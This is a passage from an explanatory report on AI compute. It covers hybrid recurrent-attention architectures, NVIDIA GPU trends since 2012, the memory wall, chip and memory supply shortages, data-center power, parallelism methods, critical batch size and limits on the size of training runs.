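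If the average answer in a training round has 8,000 tokens and the longest has 32,000, a system that waits for every answer to finish uses only a quarter of its generation slots on average. Developers can fill the idle slots by starting new answers before the round ends, but the model then learns partly from answers generated by an older version of itself.

### Recurrence that runs in parallel

What makes an RNN so hard to parallelize is the tanh in its update rule. Without it, the update becomes linear, and many recent designs use the form

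S_t = S_{t−1} A_t + B_t

where S_t is the state, now a matrix, and A_t and B_t depend on the current token. Two steps in a row give S₂ = S₀ A₁A₂ + (B₁A₂ + B₂), which has the same form as a single step. A chip can therefore merge the steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and cover 8,192 tokens in 13 rounds. Programmers call this a parallel scan.

Multiplying full matrices at every merge would be expensive, so designers restrict A_t. In Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, it simply scales each entry of the state up or down. Gu and Dao also wrote a kernel that does the scan in the chip's fast memory and never writes the intermediate states to slow memory. (Dao had used a similar approach in FlashAttention, a fast kernel for attention.)

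*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), by Merrill and colleagues, examines the family of linear RNNs that includes Mamba and finds that Mamba cannot solve problems outside TC⁰ either. Scaling the entries of the state is not enough to track cups that change places in the shell game. A richer A_t removes this limit. DeltaNet, another linear RNN, uses matrices such as I − 2kkᵀ, which swaps two entries of the state when k = (1, −1)/√2. Such a network can track the cups and still train in parallel. The parallelism tradeoff is therefore looser than the transformer's limits suggest, because allowing a logarithmic number of rounds makes more problems solvable with little loss of speed.

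Any recurrent state has a fixed size, though, so it can't hold every detail of a long text. Attention is good at looking up an exact earlier word, so hybrid models keep a few attention layers among the recurrent ones. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of 72 hybrids in which the best designs had three to six linear recurrent layers for each attention layer.

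Merrill and colleagues ran the most useful test of quality, because they changed little besides the architecture. They took Olmo 3, a transformer with about 7 billion weights, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, a version of DeltaNet that can also let old information fade. In the first stage of training, on up to 6 trillion tokens, the resulting hybrid reached the same prediction error as Olmo 3 with 35% fewer tokens. It needed 49% fewer tokens to match Olmo 3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The two models trained at about the same speed per token.

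After that first stage, the hybrid was worse than Olmo 3 at code and general question answering, but it led in every main category after the next. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. More than half of that gap came from a different method of preparing the model for long texts. With the same method as Olmo 3, the hybrid scored 76.9. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 was slightly better.

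*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) examines which words each of the two model types predicts better. Transformers were better at predicting a closing bracket when the opening bracket was visible earlier in the text, as expected if attention is better for looking things up.

### How much faster hybrids are

A Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about 1 MiB regardless of the text's length, compared with 128 MiB for the attention layer described above. Replacing three quarters of the attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers shrinks the cache for 32,000 tokens to about a quarter of its original size. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that Kimi Linear, an experimental 2025 hybrid from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also uses up to 75% less memory, and generates output up to six times as fast with a million tokens of input.

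Linear attention saves little cache on short texts. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) reports that it becomes faster than full attention at about 8,000 tokens. In measurements from *dQwen3.5* (2026), a small hybrid was slower than its full-attention counterpart on short sequences but faster on longer ones. *Distill-then-Replace* (2026) isolates the effect by replacing more and more of a single model's attention layers with linear ones. Each increase raised generation speed, most of all for long inputs.

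NVIDIA has published larger gains for its Nemotron 3 models, which consist mainly of Mamba-2 layers and mixture-of-experts layers (which use only some of their weights for each token). *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports 3.3 times the total output of Qwen3-30B, a transformer of similar size, on the same GPU with 8,000 tokens of input and 16,000 of output. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports up to 7.5 times for a larger model, but the comparison model, Qwen3.5-122B, is also a hybrid, so much of that gap must come from something other than replacing attention. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) claims that the largest model in the family, with 550 billion weights, has five times the output of other leading open models at similar accuracy. NVIDIA made all these measurements itself, and they count tokens for all users together, so an individual user may see a smaller gain.

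By the summer of 2026, hybrids were among the largest open models. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with a million-token context and 2.8 trillion weights, of which it uses 104 billion for each token. Three in every four attention layers are linear, whereas its predecessor used full attention throughout, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). Moonshot says that all the changes in K3 combined made training about 2.5 times as efficient, so the share due to linear attention is unknown.

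### More tokens for each reading of the weights

Hybrids shrink the cache, but the chip still has to read the weights for each token. Speculative decoding can produce several tokens per reading. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, as it would a prompt. It keeps the guesses before the first mistake and adds one token of its own. If each guess has an 80% chance of being right and the small model makes four, each pass yields about 3.4 tokens on average.

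The quality of the text stays the same because the large model determines which guesses are kept. Nemotron 3 Super doesn't need a separate small model because its developers trained it to predict several tokens ahead and use those predictions as guesses. The method uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle, so it helps less when a large batch of users already keeps them busy.

Diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once, can also shorten the wait, but they may not replace step-by-step reasoning. Liu and colleagues proved that if the underlying network is limited to TC⁰, further rounds of refinement do not get it out, however many there are. (Their proof assumes an output of fixed size, so it leaves open what happens when the text grows.)

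Keeping all the weights in fast on-chip memory also cuts the delay, but it takes a lot of silicon. The 70 GB of weights in the example would fill the shared caches of 1,400 H100s. Liu and colleagues cite the Cerebras CS-3, a chip made from an entire silicon wafer, as an example of hardware built around fast on-chip memory, and call for more investment in processors that do sequential work quickly.

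### Training or use?

Parallel hardware accounts for only part of the time and memory that generation takes. An RNN also writes one token at a time and has to read its weights for each one. The transformer adds a cache that grows with the text and a need to write out reasoning that a recurrent network could partly carry in its state. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves that for some problems a hybrid of the two architectures needs fewer written steps than a transformer, which would save time on each answer to those problems.

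Choosing transformers also had a disadvantage in training. If Merrill and colleagues' result holds for other models, developers who used attention alone needed about one and a half times as many tokens as a good hybrid to reach the same prediction error. That is much smaller than the factor of 300 in the example of an RNN reading a single text. The hybrid was also not readily available in 2017, because efficient parallel methods for training these richer linear RNNs came years later.

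On this evidence, parallel hardware has mainly moved sequential work from training to use, and reinforcement learning has brought part of it back into training. Parallel hardware has set few absolute limits on what models can do, because a transformer can write out intermediate steps when it can't solve a problem in one pass. The remaining limit is the time those steps take. A robot may need an answer before the model has generated many tokens, and a million-token chain of reasoning takes 2.4 hours at 114 tokens a second, even if thousands of other GPUs are free.

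## Data-center GPUs since 2012: what got faster and what lagged

A GPU generating text one token at a time spends nearly all its time fetching weights from memory, so faster arithmetic hardly helps. Chip designers have improved both arithmetic and memory since 2012, but by very different amounts, as seven of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs show. The arithmetic speeds below are peak rates in trillion FLOP/s. They exclude the doubling that NVIDIA advertises for matrices with zeros in a set pattern. A dash means the format gave no extra speed or the chip had no dedicated link to other GPUs.

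| Chip | 32-bit, ordinary units | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link to other GPUs | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X (Kepler, 2012) | 3.9 | – | – | – | 6 GB | 0.25 TB/s | – | 235 W |
| P100 (Pascal, 2016) | 10.6 | 21 | – | – | 16 GB | 0.73 TB/s | 0.16 TB/s | 300 W |
| V100 (Volta, 2017) | 15.7 | 125 | – | – | 16 GB | 0.9 TB/s | 0.3 TB/s | 300 W |
| A100 (Ampere, 2020) | 19.5 | 312 | 624 | 1,248 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 0.6 TB/s | 400 W |
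| H100 (Hopper, 2022) | 67 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 700 W |
| B200 (Blackwell, 2024) | 80 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | about 1,000 W |
| Rubin (2026) | 130 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 3.0 TB/s | not listed |

Most of these figures are NVIDIA's own. The V100's figures come from an NVIDIA white paper (2017), and the A100's speeds come from slides hosted by ACM, a computing society. The B200's figures come from *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, a talk by NVIDIA's chief scientist, Dally (2024). The speeds in the talk assume the pattern of zeros, which doubles them. NVIDIA first described Rubin with 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s links, but its later product page lists the lower values.

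Rubin's ordinary units do 33 times as many 32-bit operations a second as the K20X. Its tensor cores do almost 9,000 times as many operations a second in 4-bit format as the K20X does in 32-bit. Memory bandwidth grew 77-fold from the K20X to Rubin.

### Shorter numbers

Computers store decimal numbers much as scientists write them, with a sign, some significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. A 32-bit number has 23 bits for the digits and 8 for the exponent. Developers often train models in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps all 8 exponent bits but has only 7 bits for the digits, so it covers the same range less precisely. A 4-bit number has 16 possible patterns. In NVIDIA's version, its size can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, and each small block of numbers shares a scaling factor.

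Shorter numbers save memory and bandwidth. They also allow smaller multipliers, because a multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. Designers can therefore fit more multipliers on a chip.

Neural networks tolerate this rounding well when answering questions. Gholami, Yao and colleagues write in *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) that it is relatively easy to run a trained model with 4-bit weights with little loss of accuracy. Training is harder because each step changes the weights by tiny amounts that a coarse format can round away. Developers therefore usually keep a more precise copy of the weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it trained a large model mostly in 8 bits.

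### Where a 5,000-fold gain came from

Dally compares each chip's peak speed at running a trained network, using whichever number format is fastest and including the doubling from skipping zeros. By that measure, speed rose about 5,000-fold from the K20X to the B200. He breaks the gain into factors, and NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) gives an earlier breakdown that stops at the H100.

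| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Matrix instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 | 3 |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 | 2 |
| Larger chip area | – | 2 |
| All together | 1,000 | 4,800 |

Nearly all of the speedup from the H100 to the B200 came from moving to 4-bit number formats and putting two large dies in one package. Matrix instructions and sparsity added nothing to it.

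Matrix instructions helped by doing more arithmetic per instruction, which spreads out the energy a chip spends reading each instruction and fetching its data. Dally puts that overhead at about 30 picojoules, compared with 1.5 for one 16-bit multiplication and addition. A tensor core instruction does 110 picojoules of arithmetic for the same overhead, which reduces the overhead from 95% of the total energy to about 21%. Eliminating the remaining overhead would save only about a fifth of the energy, so little further gain is possible from this source.

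Transistors are still getting smaller, but twelve years of shrinking contributed only a factor of three to the speedup. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, 1.6 times as many as Blackwell's 208 billion. Designers can also increase chip area by joining more pieces of silicon, but each added piece needs manufacturing capacity and electricity. The B200 already draws about four times as much power as the K20X, so Dally puts the gain in energy efficiency at 1,250 times rather than 5,000.

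Sparsity leaves more room for speedups in principle. NVIDIA's chips skip zeros only if there are two in every group of four weights. Gholami and colleagues report that developers can zero out up to 80% of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy if the zeros may fall anywhere. A chip that skipped all those zeros would do as little as a fifth of the arithmetic, but scattered zeros break up the regular blocks that make tensor cores fast.

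Number formats can be halved at most twice more, from four bits to two and then to one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, thinks most of the easy gains are gone. Its *What you need to know about AI chips* also gives a rule of thumb that halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed. By that rule, going from 32 bits to 4 would make a chip about 8 times faster, well below Dally's factor of 32. NVIDIA introduced shorter formats and matrix instructions partly in the same hardware units, so their contributions are hard to separate, and the total gain is more reliable than the breakdown.

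NVIDIA's Rubin devotes more of the chip to short number formats but doesn't introduce a shorter one. It is 3.5 times as fast as the B200 in 8-bit and 4-bit formats but only 1.6 times as fast in 16-bit, which matches the increase in transistors. Researchers whose methods need 16 bits therefore get less than half the improvement. Physics simulations that use 64-bit numbers get no speedup over the H100 on the ordinary units, which perform 33 trillion operations a second on Rubin, compared with 34 trillion on the H100.

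Dally expects better sparsity, number formats and, notably, data movement to bring another factor of ten, though his company sells the chips.

### The memory wall

Computer scientists noticed decades ago that processor speed was increasing faster than memory speed. In 1995, William Wulf and Sally McKee called the consequence the memory wall. For example, a program might find four in five of the numbers it needs in the cache and have to fetch the fifth from main memory. If that fetch takes more than five clock ticks, the processor waits more than one tick per number on average, and faster arithmetic cannot remove the wait.

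Gholami and colleagues found that, over 20 years, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware rose 60,000-fold, while memory bandwidth rose 100-fold and the bandwidth between chips rose 30-fold. At these rates, the arithmetic intensity (operations per byte of memory traffic) that a program needs to keep a chip busy almost doubles every two years.

To run at full speed in 16 bits, a program must do 139 FLOP for each byte it moves to or from memory on NVIDIA's V100, and 295 on the H100. The K20X, working in 32 bits, required only 16. A program that does 100 FLOP per byte can therefore reach the K20X's peak speed, but only 72% of the V100's and 34% of the H100's. It still runs faster on the H100 than on the V100, by the ratio of their memory bandwidths.

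More recent rates are less lopsided:

| Growth every two years | Arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Links between chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gholami and colleagues, 20 years of servers | 3.0× | 1.6× | 1.4× |
| Epoch AI, 2023, 47 AI chips | 1.8× | 1.4× | – |
| Epoch AI, November 2026, since 2015 | 2.6× | – | – |
| V100 to Rubin, 16-bit | 2.2× | 2.0× | 1.7× |

The second row comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which compares chips at the same number format. In the third row, the format can change, which explains much of the difference between the two rows. The last row is based on two chips from one company, though ending the comparison at the B200 gives a similar result.

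At 16 bits, the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has stopped widening. To keep its arithmetic units busy, the B200 needs 313 FLOP per byte, barely more than the H100, and Rubin needs only 208. At 4 bits, Rubin needs about 1,800, almost nine times as many. A matrix multiplication in 4 bits moves a quarter as many bytes as in 16, so it does only four times as many operations per byte. Memory bandwidth therefore limits Rubin more at 4 bits, the precision behind its headline speed, than at 16.

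Designers have responded to the problem. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first measure accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

Data still moves most slowly between chips. A Rubin GPU can move 19.2 TB/s to and from its own memory, 3 TB/s to and from the other 71 GPUs in its rack, and 0.45 TB/s over the network beyond the rack. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) describes communication as the dominant cost when a model runs across many chips. Messages also take time to arrive however much bandwidth a link has, and this delay separately limits training.

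Memory size has also affected which networks people design. Gholami and colleagues plotted the training memory of well-known networks against the memory of GPUs of the time, and found that researchers introduced larger designs each time the memory of a single GPU grew. Large companies could split a model across many chips, but most researchers found that difficult. One software technique, rematerialization, can ease the limit by discarding many intermediate results and recalculating them when training needs them again. It can cut the memory for those results up to fivefold, with 20% more arithmetic.

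### Leaving CUDA

A laboratory unhappy with NVIDIA's balance of arithmetic and memory, or with its prices, can use other chips, such as Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, or AMD's GPUs. The main obstacle to switching is software. NVIDIA's CUDA software platform was already more than ten years old in 2017, when the company listed TensorFlow and several other frameworks with versions tuned for the V100. NVIDIA says code optimized for Blackwell also carries over to Rubin.

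Moving a program built from standard PyTorch operations to another company's chips can be fairly easy, because PyTorch calls that company's library instead of NVIDIA's. AMD's software copies much of CUDA's interface, and a tool translates CUDA source code for it. TPUs rely on a compiler, XLA, that works best when it knows the size of every array in advance.

Custom kernels take the most work to port. Engineers have to redesign each one for the new chip and replace the code that moves data between chips. Then they must check that training still works, since different hardware may add numbers in a different order and round them differently.

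The largest laboratories have trained models on chips other than NVIDIA GPUs. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes training across several groups of 8,960 TPUs, and the company also trained Gemini 3 on TPUs. Anthropic said in October 2025 that it used TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and NVIDIA GPUs. It announced a deal for up to a million TPUs but called Amazon its primary training partner. The same month, Amazon opened a cluster of nearly half a million Trainium2 chips for Anthropic to train and run Claude.

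The AMD example is smaller. In November 2025, the start-up Zyphra reported training a model with 8.3 billion weights on 1,024 AMD GPUs. This shows that the software can support a complete training run, but not that it works equally well at a hundred times the scale.

Large buyers have more reason to switch because most of the cost is the same whether a company buys a thousand chips or a million. If switching takes 100 engineers one year, at $1 million each, it costs $100 million. A laboratory that spends $10 billion a year on chips would recover that with a saving of 1%. A university group with one server has little reason to try, and will use whatever hardware already runs its code.

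NVIDIA still accounted for over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Google shipped the second-largest number of chips. Use of alternatives to NVIDIA's chips is growing quickly. Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped computing power equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that Amazon's chip unit has also obtained more manufacturing capacity.

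Switching doesn't avoid the chip shortage, however, because nearly all these companies depend on the same manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, and the same three memory suppliers.

### How many chips the industry can build

An AI chip needs a processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and packaging that joins them. TSMC makes the processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. TSMC then places both side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a process called CoWoS. Chip production can grow only as fast as the supply of processors, HBM or packaging, whichever is scarcest.

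Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. They could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, whereas more packaging or HBM required new production lines. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck until early 2025 and memory after that. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027 and wafers to become a more serious constraint.

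By late 2026, all three were short. At an Arizona ceremony in December, TSMC's chief executive joked to customers that he had no more wafers to share, a remark that Mint's *‘No more wafers’* connects to a real supply crunch. He had already called packaging capacity "extremely tight" in July, according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026).

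Packaging capacity is short despite rapid expansion. TSMC could process roughly 15,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 70,000 two years later. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of over 106,000 in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. It also reports that waits for new equipment have grown to as long as eight months, and that Rubin may take up to seven times as long to test as the H100's generation. TSMC has not confirmed the reported price increase.

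The memory shortage may last longest. HBM takes up factory capacity that could make ordinary memory for phones and computers. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* quotes a Samsung executive's estimate that HBM could make up nearly 30% of memory-chip production in 2027, up from 20% the year before. Micron's chief executive expects supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). These forecasts deserve some caution because sellers benefit when buyers expect scarcity, but the current shortage is easier to establish because memory prices have risen steeply for everyone.

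### Larger clusters and the power they need

Chips also need electricity. NVIDIA plans for 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt data center, or 2,500 watts for each GPU and its share of the other equipment. At that rate, a million GPUs would need 2.5 gigawatts. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so today's decisions about power limit how many chips companies can run in 2028.

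The largest clusters have still grown quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 clusters and reports that the computing power of the leading systems grew about 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both rose about 1.6-fold a year. Their power use doubled annually. The largest in March 2025 was Colossus, in Memphis, with 200,000 chips and a power demand of 300 megawatts.

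In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked its successor, Colossus 2, first among operating AI data centers, at about 946 megawatts. By November, Epoch AI estimated the site's capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If each chip in Colossus counts as one H100, the record rose 7.5-fold in 20 months, compared with the 4.6-fold increase the trend predicted. Two record holders are too few to show that growth has accelerated, but growth in the largest data centers has not slowed. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

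Power use rose only about threefold between the two Colossus sites, so the rest of the gain in computation came from more computation per watt. How much a limit on electricity constrains computation therefore depends partly on chip design. The B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100, so a company with a fixed power supply can do roughly three times as much computation by replacing its A100s with B200s.

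Other limits depend only on chip supply or only on hardware and software design. If a laboratory could run enough experiments or serve enough users with twice as many identical chips, the constraint is supply. If a program uses 34% of each H100 because it moves too much data, it will also use 34% of a second H100. Buying more H100s increases total output, but only a different chip or a different program can raise that percentage.

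Designers usually address the memory wall by adding HBM to keep the arithmetic units busy, but this worsens the shortage of HBM, the part that the industry finds hardest to supply. NVIDIA's B300, a later version of the B200, has 288 GB of HBM, enough for two H200s, the version of the H100 with more memory (141 GB). HBM made up about half of the cost of AI chip components at the start of 2024 and about two thirds by the end of 2025.

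## How large a single training run can get

A company with a million chips can run thousands of separate experiments at once. Using all the chips for one training run is harder, because they have to keep exchanging results, and those exchanges take up a larger share of the time as the number of chips grows.

Making the run longer helps only up to a point. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* notes that runs rarely last more than six months, since hardware and methods go out of date in the meantime. Training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects it to reach nine months by around 2027 and sees economic reasons not to go much beyond that. Larger runs will then need more chips or faster ones.

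A training run consists of many steps. In each one, the model makes predictions for a batch of text (the forward pass). Backpropagation then runs through the layers in reverse (the backward pass) to compute the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the change to make to each weight. The optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the weights. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the steps have to run one after another, and extra chips can speed up the run only by sharing the work within a step.

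### Four ways to share a step

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups add up their gradients before updating the weights, so each group receives about two numbers per weight per step.

Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix across several chips. Each chip then computes only part of a result, so the chips must combine their parts after every one or two matrix multiplications.

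In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds different layers and passes its output to the next chip. If the whole batch moved through eight stages together, seven would always be idle. Developers therefore split the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the pipeline. With p stages and m microbatches, each stage is idle for (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time, or 18% for 8 stages and 32 microbatches. A newer schedule eliminates this idle time by postponing calculations that no other stage is waiting for, but it needs at least 2p − 1 microbatches.

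Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models. It puts the experts on different chips, and each token's data travels to the chip that holds its expert.

*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives a formula for the traffic that each method causes. The last column below applies these formulas to a model with 121 billion weights, arranged in 100 blocks of two matrices each, and a batch of 4 million tokens. Training uses 4,096 GPUs, divided as they were for Falcon-180B. They hold 64 copies of the model, each split into 8 pipeline stages, with every matrix split into 8 pieces.

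| Method | What the chips send | When | Numbers sent per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients for all weights | Once per step | 15 trillion |
| Tensor | Partial results of multiplications | In every layer | 138 trillion |
| Pipeline | Outputs of a stage | Between stages | 0.7 trillion |
| Expert (if each block had 8 experts) | Inputs for the experts | Between blocks | 8.5 trillion |

On H100s, the arithmetic for this step takes at least 0.7 seconds. The tensor-parallel traffic, 67 GB per GPU in 16-bit format, takes 0.15 seconds over the fast links inside a server but 1.3 seconds over the network between servers. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism among chips with fast links and use the other parallelism methods across the slower network.

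Combining methods of dividing the work keeps traffic down, because the numbers of divisions multiply (splitting the work 64, 8 and 8 ways gives 4,096 parts) while the traffic from each method is added. In a simplified case where network bandwidth is the only constraint, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that a cluster with 16 times as many GPUs should have twice as many copies of the model, twice as many pipeline stages and four times as many pieces per matrix.

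### The critical batch size

Data and pipeline parallelism both divide the batch, so a bigger batch provides work for more chips, but the benefit eventually runs out. A gradient computed from a few examples is mostly noise. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise and allows a larger change to the weights, so at first doubling the batch roughly halves the number of steps needed. Once the average is accurate, further examples add almost nothing.

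McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described this tradeoff with an equation. A run that aims for a given level of performance needs at least S_min steps, however large its batches, and at least E_min examples, however small its batches. The actual numbers, S and E, are related by

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is E_min/S_min, the minimum number of examples divided by the minimum number of steps. A run with batches of that size takes twice both minimums. With batches ten times larger, a run takes 1.1 times the minimum steps but 11 times the minimum examples. Compared with the run at the critical batch size, it takes 45% fewer steps but does 5.5 times as much arithmetic.

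Batch size limits the number of chips because each chip needs enough work to stay busy, about 300 tokens at a time for an H100. With eight pipeline stages and the minimum of 15 microbatches, a batch of 4 million tokens can keep 889 copies of the model busy. If each matrix is split across eight GPUs, the total is about 57,000 GPUs. Adding pipeline stages doesn't raise this total, because a longer pipeline needs more microbatches. With more chips, each would have to work on smaller pieces and would be left waiting for memory or the network.

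McCandlish and colleagues estimated the critical batch size from the noise in the gradient. On eight tasks, their estimate was within about a factor of ten of the largest useful batch. But their theory assumes a simpler rule for updating the weights than Adam, which most language model developers use. Merrill, Arora and colleagues measured the limit directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025). They took partly trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, continued training them with different batch sizes for 2 billion tokens, and looked for the batch size at which the prediction error began to rise. The noise method had underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude.

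In both models, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and leveled off at about 17 million tokens. Developers can therefore start with small batches and enlarge them during training. When Merrill and colleagues did this with the smaller model, it needed 43% fewer steps and ended with a slightly lower error.

The critical batch size depends much more on the amount of training data than on the size of the model. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights for *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024). They defined the critical batch size as the largest batch that needs at most 20% more steps than perfect scaling would. Their fitted curves imply that making a model eight times larger multiplies the critical batch size by 1.2 if the amount of data stays the same, and by 2.7 if the data grows in proportion.

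*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the law for the critical batch size in tokens as 22.91 × D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. Epoch AI gives the constant as 17.75. For 15 trillion training tokens, the two versions put the critical batch size at 36 million and 28 million tokens, respectively, though a run that large is far beyond the range of the experiments behind the law.

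A related quantity is the batch size that gives the lowest error for a fixed number of training tokens. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, compares several published laws for this batch size. For 15 trillion training tokens, their estimates range from 14 million to 100 million tokens per batch. In Schaipp's own fit, the best batch size grows 3.7-fold when the data grows tenfold. Larger batches therefore offset only part of the growth in data, and the number of training steps still grows 2.7-fold.

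### The latency limit

Even with unlimited chips, each calculation and message takes some time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use this to work out the largest possible run. They assume 20 training tokens per weight, which Google DeepMind's Chinchilla study found to be roughly optimal. A model with N weights then trains on 20N tokens, which takes 20N/b steps with b tokens per batch.

Each of the model's L blocks contains two matrix multiplications that have to run in order. The forward pass through the model therefore takes 2L multiplications in a row, and the backward pass takes another 2L. If each one takes at least t seconds, including the exchange of results, a step lasts at least 4Lt. Multiplying by the number of steps gives

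training time ≥ 80 × N × L × t / b

Suppose a run can last up to three months, or 7.9 million seconds, with L = 100, b = 4 million and t = 10 microseconds. That allows two billion steps of 4 milliseconds each, and the largest model that can be trained has about 4 × 10¹⁴ weights. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, or 120N² in total, which is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use 9 microseconds for t. They measured a minimum of 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100 with NVIDIA's standard library, and they add about the same amount for the network. Today's runs are far from this limit. They estimate that a single matrix multiplication in Falcon-180B's training took about a millisecond, roughly a hundred times as long as the delay.

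The maximum compute depends on the square of each of b, L, t and the training time. Doubling the batch size or halving the delay quadruples it, and training for nine months instead of three raises it ninefold. Squaring also magnifies any error in the assumptions, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the result reliable only to within a factor of ten to a hundred.

Developers who want a model that is cheap to run often train a smaller one on more than 20 tokens per weight. This lowers the limit on the size of a training run, because more of the compute goes into steps that have to run in order. At 200 tokens per weight and the same batch size, the largest possible run is 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a tenth of the limit at 20 tokens per weight.

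Erdil and Schneider-Joseph normally assume that batch size and depth grow at about the same rate, so the two effects cancel. In their optimistic case, batch size grows with roughly the cube root of training compute, as researchers at DeepSeek reported, and the limit rises to 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP. A run that large would use more energy than the world consumes in a year, so latency would no longer be the main constraint. But many of DeepSeek's models trained on more than 20 tokens per weight, so the same growth may not apply to the models in this calculation.

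### Where utilization starts to fall

Chips become inefficient long before a run reaches the latency limit. Under the 20-token rule, a model with ten times as many weights needs a hundred times as much compute, and so a hundred times as many chips to finish in the same three months. But with the same batch size, each step involves only ten times as much arithmetic, so each chip gets a tenth of the work per step, in smaller pieces that require more data movement per FLOP.

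Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated training on clusters of H100s. For ordinary models trained for three months, utilization fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain when the run exceeded about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The threshold for the older A100 was slightly higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because the H100 improved on the A100's arithmetic speed more than on its memory and network.

Past this threshold, adding chips still speeds up training, but less efficiently. If utilization falls with the fourth root of the number of GPUs, a typical case in the analysis, 16 times as many GPUs do eight times as much work. At the latency limit, adding GPUs no longer increases the speed.

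The simulation assumes that GPUs never fail and leaves out some operations, such as part of the work in attention layers, so real clusters may lose efficiency sooner. Nobody has tested the prediction at full scale, since that would take millions of GPUs.

### How close the largest runs are

When Epoch AI published its estimates in 2024, the largest known run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, and Epoch AI expected runs to reach 2 × 10²⁸ in about three years.

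Epoch AI later estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. At the same growth rates, training runs would reach the utilization threshold between late 2027 and early 2028, and the latency limit in 2032 or 2033.

Developers of the leading models rarely publish their training compute, but the size of their data centers gives an upper bound for a run at a single site. Colossus 2, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could do about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months at 40% utilization, or a quarter of the threshold. If Meta's Hyperion grows to 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, as planned, it could do about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the same time. Both estimates put the largest runs near the threshold around 2028.

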